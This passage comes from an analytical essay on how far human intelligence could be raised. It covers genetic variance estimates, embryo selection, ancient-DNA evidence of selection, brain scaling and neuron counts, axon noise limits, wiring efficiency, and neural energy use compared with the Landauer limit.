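| 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 71 |

Hsu's main estimate of the room for improvement is about 100 standard deviations. For simplicity, he leaves out how common the variants are, and the estimate is right only if both versions of each variant are equally common. With the frequency in his own example, the room for improvement is a third as large.

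Nobody has come near such a genome by chance. The probability of having none of the 10,000 unfavourable versions is 0.9 to the power 10,000, or about one in 10^457. Of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, the luckiest would be expected to be about 6.7 genetic standard deviations above the mean, which would still leave them with about 800 unfavourable versions. We can therefore learn little from the most gifted people in history about the best that existing variants could do.

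The estimate of 10,000 variants is uncertain. Hsu compared several thousand people and calculated that two people one standard deviation apart in ability differ at about 40 extra DNA sites. If 40 variants account for one standard deviation and p is between 0.1 and 0.2, N is near 10,000. But chance alone could have produced a difference of 50 to 100 sites in his data, so the result is better evidence that the number is not much higher than 10,000 than that it is close to 10,000. The number can't be very low either, because early genetic studies would then have found variants with large effects.

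Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, consider how people might achieve some of this improvement in steps. Parents using in vitro fertilisation could test several embryos and choose the one with the highest predicted IQ. With a heritability of 0.5, the genetic part of ability varies between full siblings with a standard deviation of about 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above their mean, so selection with a perfect genetic prediction would gain about 11.5 points. Selection with the 2026 polygenic score would gain about 6.

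If genetic variation did not run out, ten generations of perfect selection would raise IQ by about 115 points, or nearly eight standard deviations. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years, but large effects could accumulate over generations. Making eggs and sperm from stem cells could speed this up. *Iterated embryo selection*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how laboratories might run several rounds of selection without waiting for children to grow up.

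### Would the effects keep adding up?

Breeders have moved some traits far beyond their original range. Hsu cites a maize experiment in which more than 100 generations of selection for high and low oil content have produced lines that differ by 32 of the original standard deviations. Farm chickens lay almost one egg a day, compared with about one a month for wild chickens. New mutations probably contributed to the maize result, but both cases show that selection can produce individuals far beyond the best in a natural population.

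The same arithmetic gives an implausible result for height. Hsu's method gives a similar number of variants for height, which has a heritability of about 0.8, and implies that a person with none of the height-reducing variants would be about 30 standard deviations taller than average. A standard deviation is about 7 centimetres, so this person would be 2.1 metres taller than average, or nearly 3.9 metres tall, and their heart and skeleton would almost certainly fail. The variants' effects must therefore stop adding up at some point, but the genetic data don't show where that point is.

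Hsu gives a good reason why the effects of genetic variants add up among living people. If two unfavourable variants each have a frequency of 10%, only 1% of people have both, so any special effect of the combination contributes little to the differences between people. But nearly everyone in his example has between 900 and 1,100 unfavourable variants. A genome with none is ten times as far from the average of 1,000 as a genome with 900, and effects that add up within the range could stop doing so long before that point.

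Lin and colleagues looked for such a bend and found none, but their test could easily have missed one. Suppose someone whose variants add up to x genetic standard deviations really reaches 10 × (1 − e^(−x/10)). A person predicted to be at 3 would be at 2.6, and one predicted to be at 33 would be at only 9.6. Because existing genetic scores capture only a small part of the genetic variation, the bend would be less than half as large as the sampling error in a group of 2,200 people, which is about the size of theirs. Test makers also adjust IQ scores to fit a bell-shaped curve, which can hide a bend. Even if this formula were right, the best genome would be well beyond anyone who has ever lived.

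Side effects could also grow as ability moves further from today's average. Most variants affect several traits, and trade-offs that hardly matter among ordinary people may become serious at an extreme. A genetic correlation of just 0.1 between ability and some harmful trait would be easy to overlook among living people, but with that correlation, raising ability by 33 standard deviations would move the harmful trait by 3.3 standard deviations.

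Some of the apparent genetic effects may also come from family and society. If a score keeps only half its predictive power when siblings are compared, choosing a genome by that score would produce about half the expected gain. This error affects attempts to use the room for improvement more than it affects how much room there is, since the variants that do matter would exist even if researchers had not found them.

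These objections make a figure such as 24 standard deviations unbelievable as a forecast, and an IQ scale has no meaning that far from the people who define it. But they give much less reason to think that there is almost no room for improvement, which would require the genetic effects to stop adding up just beyond the most able living people. The argument also doesn't cover better designs, because it considers only new combinations of variants that people already have.

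### Most of the variation has little to do with brain size

The genetic variants that affect intelligence mostly don't seem to work by enlarging the brain. If they did, the difficulty of giving birth to babies with bigger heads and feeding bigger brains might soon limit further improvement. Even if brain size and IQ correlate at 0.3, size accounts for only 9% of the variation in IQ. Among people with the same brain volume, IQ would still have a standard deviation of 14.3 points, compared with 15 for everyone.

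The link between brain size and test scores is weaker still within families. Small early studies found no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to score higher. In 2019 James Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with brain scans of 1,022 people and found a correlation of 0.18, after correcting for errors in the tests. Larger brains therefore probably raise ability a little, but brain size accounts for only about 3% of the differences between siblings.

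### What changed in the last 10,000 years

Ancient DNA can show whether variants linked to ability became more common. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) used the largest collection, assembled by David Reich's laboratory at Harvard, to study 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years. Migration also changes how common variants are, so the researchers first used each person's genetic similarity to all the others to predict which variants they carried. They then tested whether knowing when the person lived improved the prediction. The polygenic score for height had seemed to change strongly over time, but the trend disappeared after this correction for migration.

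The score for intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, and the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. Nearly all of the change came before about 2,000 years ago. It was spread over hundreds of places in the genome, as expected from selection on common variants. The schooling result also appeared with effects measured in East Asian people, which rules out the most obvious errors from West Eurasian migrations. Effects measured within families gave weaker support.

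If the score correlates at 0.30 with adult ability, a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score predicts a rise of about 3 IQ points, compared with the 11 points that 0.74 standard deviations of IQ would be. At the within-family correlation of 0.15, it predicts a rise of fewer than 2 points. The true genetic change could be larger, because variants that the score misses may have changed too.

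The selection was weak. The intelligence score rose by 0.002 standard deviations per generation, assuming 29 years per generation and so about 345 generations in 10,000 years. That rise required people one standard deviation higher on the score to have only about 0.2% more surviving children. If the variants affected thinking in the past, average ability was still rising long after human brains had stopped getting larger.

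Akbari and colleagues found no sign of selection on variants linked to brain volume, which has a genetic correlation of 0.26 with schooling. This is some evidence against the idea that human brains shrank because selection favoured smaller ones, though the test might miss weak selection.

### Selection in modern Iceland

In the twentieth century, however, selection in at least one country acted against genetic variants associated with more education. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) used DNA and family records from more than 100,000 Icelanders to estimate that the average genetic score for education fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade among people born between 1910 and 1990.

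Women one standard deviation higher on the score had 0.084 fewer children, against an average of 2.84, and had their first child seven months later. Men showed the same pattern more weakly. The later start explains most of the difference in the number of children, since the score no longer predicts that number if one excludes children born to mothers aged 21 or younger. Among women with the same education, those with higher scores still had fewer children, so schooling does not explain the whole effect.

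Averaged over men and women, people had about 2.5% fewer children for each standard deviation increase in the score, so selection was more than ten times as strong as the selection measured in ancient DNA. At the Icelandic rate, a rise of 0.63 standard deviations would disappear in about 630 years. Kong and colleagues estimate that the measured decline lowers IQ by 0.04 points per decade. If the variants missing from their score followed the same trend, the loss would be 0.30 points per decade, still a tenth of the rate at which better living conditions raised IQ in the same century.

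The direction of this selection depends on how people live. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reviews studies from several countries that found opposite relationships between education and number of children in men and women. Lower fertility among people with high scores is therefore weak evidence that their brains have a built-in drawback. It mostly reflects when people in a particular society choose to have children.

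### Can modern scores describe people of the past?

A polygenic score for intelligence is based on variants associated with high test results today, but those variants may have spread for a different reason. Schools, salaries and intelligence tests did not exist for most of the period that Akbari and colleagues studied. The variants now associated with more schooling and higher test scores also tend to go with a lower risk of diabetes. Selection for a healthier metabolism among early farmers could therefore have raised the polygenic score even if thinking ability made no difference to survival.

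The researchers separated the part of the schooling score related to cognitive ability from the part related to other qualities, such as persistence. Both parts had risen, and the difference between them was not significant, so the researchers could not tell from this comparison which trait selection had favoured.

Scores also cover only variants that still differ between people. They leave out any variant that made ancient people cleverer and then became universal, and any harmful one that has since died out, so they could miss some of the most successful selection.

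The wider genetic record suggests that selection often changed direction. Akbari and colleagues found 479 places in the genome with strong evidence of selection, where the favoured variant typically had an advantage of about 0.9%. If advantages that large had lasted for tens of thousands of years, many of the variants would have become universal in some populations and stayed absent in others, but very few such cases exist. Some variants, including one that affects how the body stores iron, became more common for several thousand years and then levelled off or declined. If variants that affect thinking had a similar history, average ability could have stayed far below what human genes allow, because no set of conditions lasted long enough for the favourable variants to accumulate.

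## Would a larger, denser or faster brain be more intelligent?

Most genetic differences that affect intelligence today have little effect on brain size. But selection might have made brains more powerful by adding neurons, speeding up signals, shrinking cells or adding long-distance connections. Each of these changes has physical drawbacks, and some researchers conclude that human brains are close to the limit of how intelligent a brain made of neurons can be.

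Hofman estimates that processing capacity would peak in a brain of about 3,500 millilitres, two to three times the present size. The engineer Peter Cochrane is more pessimistic. He, Winter and Hardwick write in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* that the human brain is within 10 to 20% of its absolute maximum. In his Scientific American article, the journalist Douglas Fox describes obstacles to all four kinds of change but gives no figure for how close humans are to a limit.

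### More neurons need more wiring

Grey matter contains the cell bodies of neurons and their local connections. White matter consists of long axons that link distant regions, most of them coated in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up signals. If every group of neurons had its own fibre to every other group, U groups would need U(U − 1) fibres, so 10 groups would need 90 and 20 would need 380. Brains avoid most of this growth by connecting each group to only some of the others. Hofman estimates that each module of the human cortex connects to about 1,000 others, which is enough for a signal to travel between any two modules in about two steps.

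White matter still grows faster than the rest of the brain. Across monkeys, apes and humans, doubling the volume of the brain roughly doubles the grey matter but multiplies the white matter by about 2.4. The last two rows of this table are Hofman's projections for hypothetical primates.

| Brain volume (ml) | Share that is white matter |
|---|---|
| 100 (a monkey) | 22% |
| 1,400 (a human) | 35% |
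| 3,000 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 65% |

Hofman calculates his peak by extending these trends. As the brain grows, the cortex and its wiring take up a larger share of it. The space left for everything else, including the cerebellum and the brain stem, would reach a maximum of 366 millilitres in a brain of 3,575 millilitres, then shrink to nothing at about 8,750 millilitres. Hofman treats that maximum as the peak of the brain's processing capacity, because a brain with more cortex and less of everything else might be worse at combining information. He thinks heat, energy supply and birth would not stop growth before that peak.

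This is a reasonable argument that primate brains can't keep growing on the same plan, but it is weak evidence about where capacity peaks. The volume of the parts outside the cortex is not a measure of intelligence, and no living primate has a brain anywhere near 3,500 millilitres. The peak is also very sensitive to the growth rate of white matter. Hofman estimates that white matter grows as brain volume to the power 1.241, give or take 0.020. Changing the power by 0.020 in either direction, while keeping white matter at 22% in the monkey brain, moves the peak to roughly 2,500 or 5,000 millilitres.

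Even by Hofman's own measure, humans have reached only about two thirds of the maximum. That would leave room for a 50% increase, so humans do not seem close to the limit.

### Elephants and whales

A larger brain doesn't always have more neurons in the regions that matter for intelligence, so the much larger brains of elephants and many whales don't show that growth beyond the human size would bring no benefit. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by grinding brain tissue into a uniform soup, staining the cell nuclei and counting them in small samples. She and her colleagues have shown that primate brains gain more neurons than other mammals' brains do for the same increase in size.

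Brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.13 in primates and 1.29 in other mammals, according to the current figures in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025). With ten times as many neurons, a primate brain is about 13 times as heavy, and another mammal's brain about 19 times. The difference arises because neurons in most mammals get larger as brain size increases, while those in primates hardly do. Fox reports that a rodent with 100 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size (*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*), so it needed no special way of packing them.

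The macaque and macaw figures in the table come from the same counting method. Birds lack the layered cortex of mammals, so the macaw's figure is for the pallium, the corresponding part of its brain.

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Northern minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
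| Human | 1.4 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |

An elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found in *The elephant brain in numbers* that 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum. They suggest that an elephant needs so many there to control its trunk. Its cortex weighs more than twice as much as a human cortex but has a third as many neurons. They counted the neurons in half the brain of one animal, though their cortical count is fairly close to an older estimate of 7 to 8 billion.

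The whale figures are more controversial. Researchers who count cells in thin slices under a microscope had put the minke whale's cortex at 12.8 billion neurons, four times the new figure. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) used the slice method to estimate that long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion cortical neurons, more than any mammal studied before, including humans. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think the slice counts sampled too little tissue and that the true number for a pilot whale is nearer 3 billion. Their minke result makes this plausible, but nobody has yet counted a pilot whale's neurons with the newer method.

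If the low counts are right, elephants and whales don't show what would happen to a primate with a larger brain, because they have fewer and more widely spaced cortical neurons than people. If the pilot whale really has 37 billion, a large number of cortical neurons is not enough to produce human abilities. Whale brains may also have grown for a reason other than intelligence. Paul Manger, who co-wrote the minke study, has proposed that they grew larger to keep working despite the heat whales lose to cold water.

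The effect of simply adding neurons to a primate brain is therefore untested above the human level. A brain at Hofman's peak of 3,500 millilitres would have about 200 billion neurons under the primate scaling rule, more than twice the human number. The neurons would be further apart and have fewer direct connections in proportion to their number, so ability would probably increase less than twofold.

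### Parrots and crows pack neurons more densely

Neurons can be packed more densely than they are in primate brains. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons of 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds have, on average, about twice as many as primates with brains of the same mass. Crows and parrots also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the region that includes the cortex in mammals. A macaw has slightly more neurons in its pallium than a macaque has in its cortex, though the macaw's brain weighs less than a quarter as much. Crows and parrots solve some problems about as well as apes do, so neurons packed this densely still seem to work well.

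This is good evidence against the idea that mammals have already reached the densest workable tissue. It's less clear that a large brain could use the same arrangement. A human brain is about 65 times as heavy as a macaw's, and signals in it travel much further, so some axons have to be thick. Dense tissue may also have drawbacks that depend on how an animal lives. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* proposes that densely packed brains may keep dolphins from diving for as long as other toothed whales.

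Primates could not easily evolve the bird arrangement, because their lineage split from that of birds over 300 million years ago and the two build their forebrains differently. Bird brains are therefore better evidence of what neurons can do than of how selection could change a human brain.

### Faster signals need thicker axons

Besides using more energy, a thicker axon takes up more space and pushes other cells further apart. At some point, the extra distance cancels out the extra speed. In 2002 Dmitri Chklovskii, Thomas Schikorski and Charles Stevens calculated that point for grey matter.

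Suppose that wiring takes up a share w of the tissue, that the other parts keep their volume, and that wires get longer as the tissue expands. Making every wire 1% thicker then makes the tissue 2w/(3 − w) per cent wider. In axons without myelin, speed grows with the square root of thickness, so signals travel 0.5% faster. Thicker wires therefore shorten delays when w is below 0.6 and lengthen them when it is above 0.6. Real grey matter is about 60% wiring, so its axons seem to have very nearly the best thickness for fast local communication.

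The calculation matches real brains impressively well, but it takes the number of neurons and connections as given. It shows that existing grey matter would not get faster if its axons were thicker, but not whether a different set of connections would do better.

Thicker axons speed up signals more in white matter, because a myelinated axon's conduction speed rises roughly in proportion to its thickness. On the same assumptions, doubling the thickness of all the axons in a brain that is 35% white matter would shorten travel times by about 30% but make the brain 2.6 times as large. Cochrane and colleagues estimate that signals spend about half of their time crossing synapses, where thicker axons don't help. The total response time would therefore fall by only about 15%.

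### Thin axons fire at random

Thinner axons would let neurons sit closer together. But axons depend on ion channels, and heat makes individual channels open and shut at random. A thick axon has thousands of other channels to outweigh one that opens by chance, but in a very thin axon, that one channel can change the voltage enough to open its neighbours and set off a pulse that the neuron never sent. Stiffer channels would open by chance less often, but Laughlin told Fox that they would take more energy to open.

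*Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007) modelled every ion channel separately in axons of different widths. Axons wider than 0.5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) were reliable. An axon 0.2 micrometres wide, the average for one common type of fibre in the cerebellum, produced about one false pulse per second. Real pulses also arrived slightly early or late, and over 2 millimetres these timing errors reduced the information in each pulse from 3.5 bits to 2.6. Below 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres, false pulses were so frequent that the axon could no longer communicate.

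This limit is fairly well supported. It appeared in models of both squid and rodent axons, which have different channels and work at very different temperatures, and it held when the researchers changed most of the models' settings by 50%. The thinnest real axons are also about 0.1 micrometres wide, so evolution seems to have made axons as thin as the noise allows.

Most axons, however, are not that thin. The side branches that connect neighbouring neurons in the cortex average about 0.3 micrometres in width. Under the assumptions of the wiring calculation, halving this width would shrink the grey matter to about half its volume, so nearly twice as many neurons could fit in the same skull, and signals would take only about 14% longer to arrive. But at 0.15 micrometres, false pulses begin to appear in mammals' cortical neurons, according to BioNumbers' *Diameters of axon above which spontaneous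 action potentials begin to appear*. The timing of real pulses would also get worse. Channel noise therefore probably rules out a tenfold increase in density, but perhaps not a twofold one.

Noise also limits how small cell bodies can be. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* simulated compartments less than 5 micrometres across and found that they fired more than 10 times per second with no input. They also seemed too small to hold enough mitochondria to power so many pulses (mitochondria make most of a cell's ATP). A brain can compensate for unreliable cells by averaging the signals of several of them, but this uses up some of the neurons that the smaller size made room for.

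### More long-distance connections take up space

A brain could also save time by letting signals reach their destination in fewer steps, but the extra links would make it wider. Cochrane and colleagues give a simple model of this trade-off. They assume 10¹⁵ memory elements, each linked to I others, so a signal needs log(10¹⁵)/log(I) steps to reach all of them. Each step takes 2 milliseconds. The width of the brain grows with the cube root of I, and signals cross it at 10 metres per second. The table uses their figures for the present brain, which are a width of 10 centimetres and 10,000 links per element.

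| Links per element | Time at synapses (ms) | Travel time (ms) | Total (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.7 | 0.6 | 100 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 2.2 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 4.6 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 18 |
| 100,000 | 6.0 | 21.5 | 28 |

Cochrane and colleagues calculate that a brain in which every element was linked to every other would be 100 metres across and take 10 seconds to respond. But the total hardly changes between 100 and 10,000 links per element. The model therefore gives little reason to expect large gains from changing the number of connections, or to think that the present number is exactly right.

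Real brains deal with the problem by specialising. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Fox that larger brains can't keep every neuron equally well connected, so they divide into more areas, each with dense connections inside it and few to the outside. The left and right halves also take on different tasks, which reduces the traffic between them. Full communication between the halves would require a much thicker corpus callosum, the bundle of axons that joins them, which would push them so far apart that the gain would disappear.

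Intelligence may depend more on which connections a brain has than on how many. Fox describes a 2009 study by Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues, who used brain scans to estimate how many intermediate areas a signal passes through. People whose signals passed through fewer areas had higher IQs. If this were right, some brains would already be better connected than most, and others could in principle become as well connected. But the study had only 19 participants. When Johann Kruschwitz and colleagues looked for the same relationship in about 1,100 people in 2018, they found none.

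### Is the wiring as short as it could be?

If brains wasted a lot of wire, shorter routes could free space for more neurons. The best-known evidence against such waste comes from *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, most of them in clusters called ganglia. Christopher Cherniak calculated the total wire length for each of the roughly 40 million possible orders of 11 clusters along the body. He reported in the 1990s that the worm's actual order needed the least wire.

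The folds of the human cortex also help to shorten connections by fitting a large surface into a compact space, with connected regions close together. Hofman calculates that a mouse brain enlarged to human size without folds would have a cortical surface of about 480 square centimetres, compared with about 2,000 in a real human brain. Folding can't increase indefinitely, because narrower folds leave smaller openings for fibres to pass through. Hofman cites a model in which the total area of these openings is greatest at a brain volume of 2,800 millilitres.

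Nervous systems use more wiring than their connections require. In 2006, Marcus Kaiser and Claus Hilgetag used a computer to rearrange neurons in the worm C. elegans and 95 areas of the macaque cortex while keeping all their connections. They found arrangements that would shorten the wiring by 48% in the worm and 32% in the macaque.

Some of the extra wire speeds communication, because long connections let signals arrive in fewer steps. When Kaiser and Hilgetag replaced long connections with short ones, paths through the network took more steps. But the rearrangements that saved 32 to 48% of the wire kept every connection, so they would not have added any steps. Other needs may explain the actual layout, such as keeping a visual area near its inputs or letting an embryo grow in a workable order. The layout could also be a local optimum. Nobody knows how much of the 32% a working macaque brain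 could save, so these results are consistent with either a modest amount of room for improvement or almost none.

### How good is Cochrane's estimate?

Cochrane and colleagues make the most precise claim in this debate, that the brain is within 10 to 20% of its maximum, but this doesn't match the model behind it. In that model, the human brain is 20 to 30% below the optimum, which means it could improve by 25 to 43%. The optimal brain would have about twice the present volume. Cochrane and colleagues don't explain how they got from the model's 20 to 30% to the 10 to 20% they claim.

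Several of their figures are also wrong or doubtful. They take white matter to be 90% of the brain, while Hofman gives 35%. This error makes the brain look harder to improve, because doubling the thickness of its axons would shorten travel times by only about 4%, instead of about 30% with Hofman's figure. They put the brain's heat at 50 watts, about three times the usual figure. They also take the human brain to be 10 centimetres across, but a ball that size holds only about 520 millilitres, not much more than a chimpanzee's brain.

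They also seem to misapply their own result on blood vessels. They calculate that blood vessels' share of the brain doubles, from 7% to 14%, when the brain becomes twice as wide and so has eight times the volume. Later they apply the same doubling to a brain with only twice the volume, which makes growth look much less useful than their calculation implies. Under the original calculation, blood supply would allow the brain's working volume to grow about 250-fold.

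Their conclusion that drugs and genetic changes could bring only minimal gains doesn't follow either. They argue that a tenfold improvement would require better insulation, faster synapses, shorter pulses and better cooling all at once. That is plausible, but it doesn't rule out a twofold improvement, which would not be minimal. If people's intelligence could double in any meaningful sense, doubling it would probably matter more than any difference between living people.

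The general shape of the result still holds. Near the brain's present size, large changes in axon speed or the number of connections change performance only slightly, and the researchers point out that this makes their conclusions less sensitive to errors in the figures. This is a good reason to doubt that a bigger or faster version of the same brain would be many times better, though it doesn't justify believing any particular percentage.

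### The same tissue could run better algorithms

Cochrane and colleagues define intelligence by how much information a brain takes in and how many memories it can compare with its present situation in a given time. They deliberately leave out the quality of its algorithms, the procedures it uses to choose a response. This makes the calculation possible, but it excludes what may be the largest source of improvement.

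The procedure can matter a great deal, as it does in searching an alphabetical list of a million names. Someone who starts at the beginning has to check 500,000 names on average. Someone who opens the list in the middle, discards the half that can't contain the name and repeats this needs about 20 checks. Both people could have the same neurons. On Cochrane's definition, the first person might count as more intelligent, because they compare more names per second.

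Human performance also seems to depend on more than how much information the brain can take in. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that the senses gather about a billion bits per second, while the actions people choose when typing, speaking or playing games convey only about 10. Doubling the input would be unlikely to double the quality of those choices. The gap does not prove that the brain's algorithms are poor, since most of what the eyes see is irrelevant to any given decision, but it does make the rate of sensory input a poor measure of intelligence.

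Differences between people support the same conclusion. People with brains of the same volume differ in IQ almost as much as people in general do. The number of cortical neurons also varies by 100% or more between individuals, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, without any sign that some people are twice as intelligent as others. Two brains of the same size and basic design can therefore perform very differently, perhaps because of better connections, fewer faulty proteins or better habits of thought. But all these brains share the human design, so the variation between them can't show how much a new design would add.

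The strongest biological argument against the possibility of a much better brain design is that very different animals have evolved similar ones. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Fox that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals all use the same basic arrangement of circuits for tasks such as vision, smell and navigation. If that arrangement evolved several times, it may be hard to improve on. But all these animals' circuits are made of slow, noisy cells of the same general kind and do many of the same jobs, such as finding food and avoiding predators. None of their ancestors had to prove theorems or plan over decades, so the similarity is weak evidence about the best arrangement for abstract reasoning.

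## How close does the brain come to the physical minimum of energy?

Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase information, so researchers can try to calculate how far the brain is from that minimum. Their estimates range from almost at the minimum to a hundred million times above it. Researchers roughly agree on how much energy the brain uses, but they count its operations in very different ways.

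### The Landauer limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Before erasure the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0, so the memory has half as many possible states. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states can't fall, so the surroundings must absorb heat to make up for the loss. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

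This formula assumes two equally likely states and surroundings at a single temperature, as the physicist David Wolpert explains in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). If a bit already has a 90% chance of being 0, erasing it removes only 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the minimum falls by about half. A computer that never erased anything could in theory avoid the limit. Neurons do erase information, because a neuron's voltage resets each time it fires.

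The brain uses about 20 watts, and its synapses pass on roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. That is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per signal, or 7 million to 70 million times the Landauer limit.

Insects are no closer to the limit. *Brain activity and cognition* cites work by Laughlin and colleagues on blowflies, whose visual system uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit, or 17 million times the limit. The review equates this with 10,000 ATP molecules, but those would supply less than 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so the two figures can't both describe the same process. Even the lower figure is nearly 300,000 times the limit.

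### Why the simple comparison is unfair

In a standard model, the random motion of molecules due to heat flips a switch by accident with probability e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the switch in place. A switch that used only the Landauer minimum, kT ln 2, would be useless because it would be wrong half the time. Each further halving of the error rate takes another kT ln 2.

| Chance of an error | Energy needed, in multiples of the Landauer limit |
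|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 7 |
| 1 in a million | 20 |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 50 |

*Physical principles for scalable neural recording* accordingly estimates that ambitious but realistic future electronics would use tens of kT per bit. Fast switching takes even more energy, because a process can reach the Landauer limit only if it runs extremely slowly. But reliability alone explains a factor of about 50, far short of 7 million.

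Graded signals need much more energy than yes-or-no signals. A synapse can have a strong or weak effect, which it produces by letting many ions through a membrane. The number of ions varies by chance, typically by about the square root of the average, so a count that averages 100 varies by about 10, and one that averages 10,000 varies by about 100. Halving the relative error therefore takes four times as many ions. If the brain uses this extra precision, counting each synaptic signal as one bit greatly overstates how much energy the brain wastes.

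### An energy audit of the cortex

William Levy, a neuroscientist at the University of Virginia, has tried to explain why a neuron uses so much more energy than the physical minimum. *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit* (Levy, Berger and Fleidervish, 2014) starts with the charge that a neuron stores on its membrane before it fires. Raising the voltage from −66 to −50 millivolts takes about 2.7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. If the timing of the resulting pulse carries 6 bits, each bit takes 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, more than 15 million times the minimum. Leaks and inhibition, the signals that make a neuron less likely to fire, make the true figure about 100 times higher.

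They argue that nearly all this energy goes into moving signals to the place where the pulse begins, and very little into adding them up there. In their example, 5,000 inputs together raise the voltage by 16 millivolts, an average of 3.2 microvolts each. Heat makes the voltage of such a membrane fluctuate by about 3.8 microvolts, so weaker inputs would be hard to tell from noise. But the 3.2 microvolts is what remains after leaks and inhibition have cancelled most of each input. Single inputs recorded in real neurons are often around a tenth of a millivolt, well above the noise. The calculation therefore doesn't show that synapses use as little energy as they could.

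Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, extended this work to the whole cortex. They started with the glucose that the brain takes in, subtracted the energy lost in turning it into ATP, and divided the rest between computation and communication. Computation here means combining inputs until a neuron reaches its firing threshold, and communication means sending pulses along axons and releasing transmitters at synapses. A preprint of the study, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation at 0.1 watts and communication at 3.5 watts. Computation in the cortex therefore uses about half a per cent of the 20 watts usually quoted for the whole brain.

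Even this small amount is about 10⁸ times the Landauer limit for the information produced. A rough check gives a similar result. If the cortex's 16 billion neurons share 0.1 watts and each fires once a second, conveying 6 bits per pulse, computation takes about 10⁻¹² joules per bit, or 350 million times the limit.

Levy and Calvert conclude that neurons use energy efficiently, given what they are made of. They calculated that a neuron would produce the most bits per joule if it collected about 2,000 synaptic inputs before firing, which is close to the 2,500 they estimated from data on real neurons.

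A simplified calculation shows why this number depends on the energy used for communication as well as computation. Suppose that a pulse's information grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, N, and that each input uses one unit of energy. If sending the pulse used no energy, the best N would be about 3, because each additional input adds less information than the last. If sending it uses a fixed 13,000 units, the best N is about 2,000, because more inputs spread that fixed energy over more information. A neuron that collected 1,000 or 4,000 inputs instead would lose less than 4% of its bits per joule.

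The match is reasonable evidence that selection for saving energy helped set the number of synapses. But the calculation varies only one feature of the neuron and holds its membranes, voltages and chemistry fixed, so it can't show whether a different kind of cell, or something other than a cell, would do the same work with far less energy.

### Cannell's case that brains are near the limit

By contrast, Jacob Cannell, who writes about artificial intelligence and neuroscience on the forum LessWrong, argues in his post *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for a computer of its size. He sets a realistic energy for a single switch, then works out how much energy the brain's wiring must use, and then how much its synapses must use.

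Cannell takes 0.1 electronvolts as the energy of an unreliable switch and 1 electronvolt as that of a reliable one, about 5 and 50 times the Landauer limit. He treats a wire or axon as a chain of tiles, each about one nanometre long. Each tile copies a bit from the tile before it and so uses at least the energy of one switch. The brain has about a million kilometres of axons and dendrites, and he assumes that they carry 10 bits per second on average. By this reasoning, this wiring needs at least 1 watt for reliable signals, or 0.1 watts for unreliable ones.

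He assumes that the more precise synapses do the equivalent of multiplying two numbers to an accuracy of 8 bits, or 256 levels. In his formula, the number of charge carriers, such as ions, must quadruple for each extra bit.

| Precision | Carriers needed | Least energy at 0.1 electronvolts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 4 | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules |
| 5 bits | 1,024 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules |
| 8 bits | 65,536 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules |

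At 8 bits, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic signals per second need 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell points out that about 100,000 ions cross the membrane during a typical synaptic signal, roughly as the formula predicts.

Together, the wiring and synapses need at least 0.2 to 2 watts. Cannell compares this with a brain that runs on 10 watts, which is 5 to 50 times his minimum. The more usual figure of 20 watts would be 10 to 100 times the minimum.

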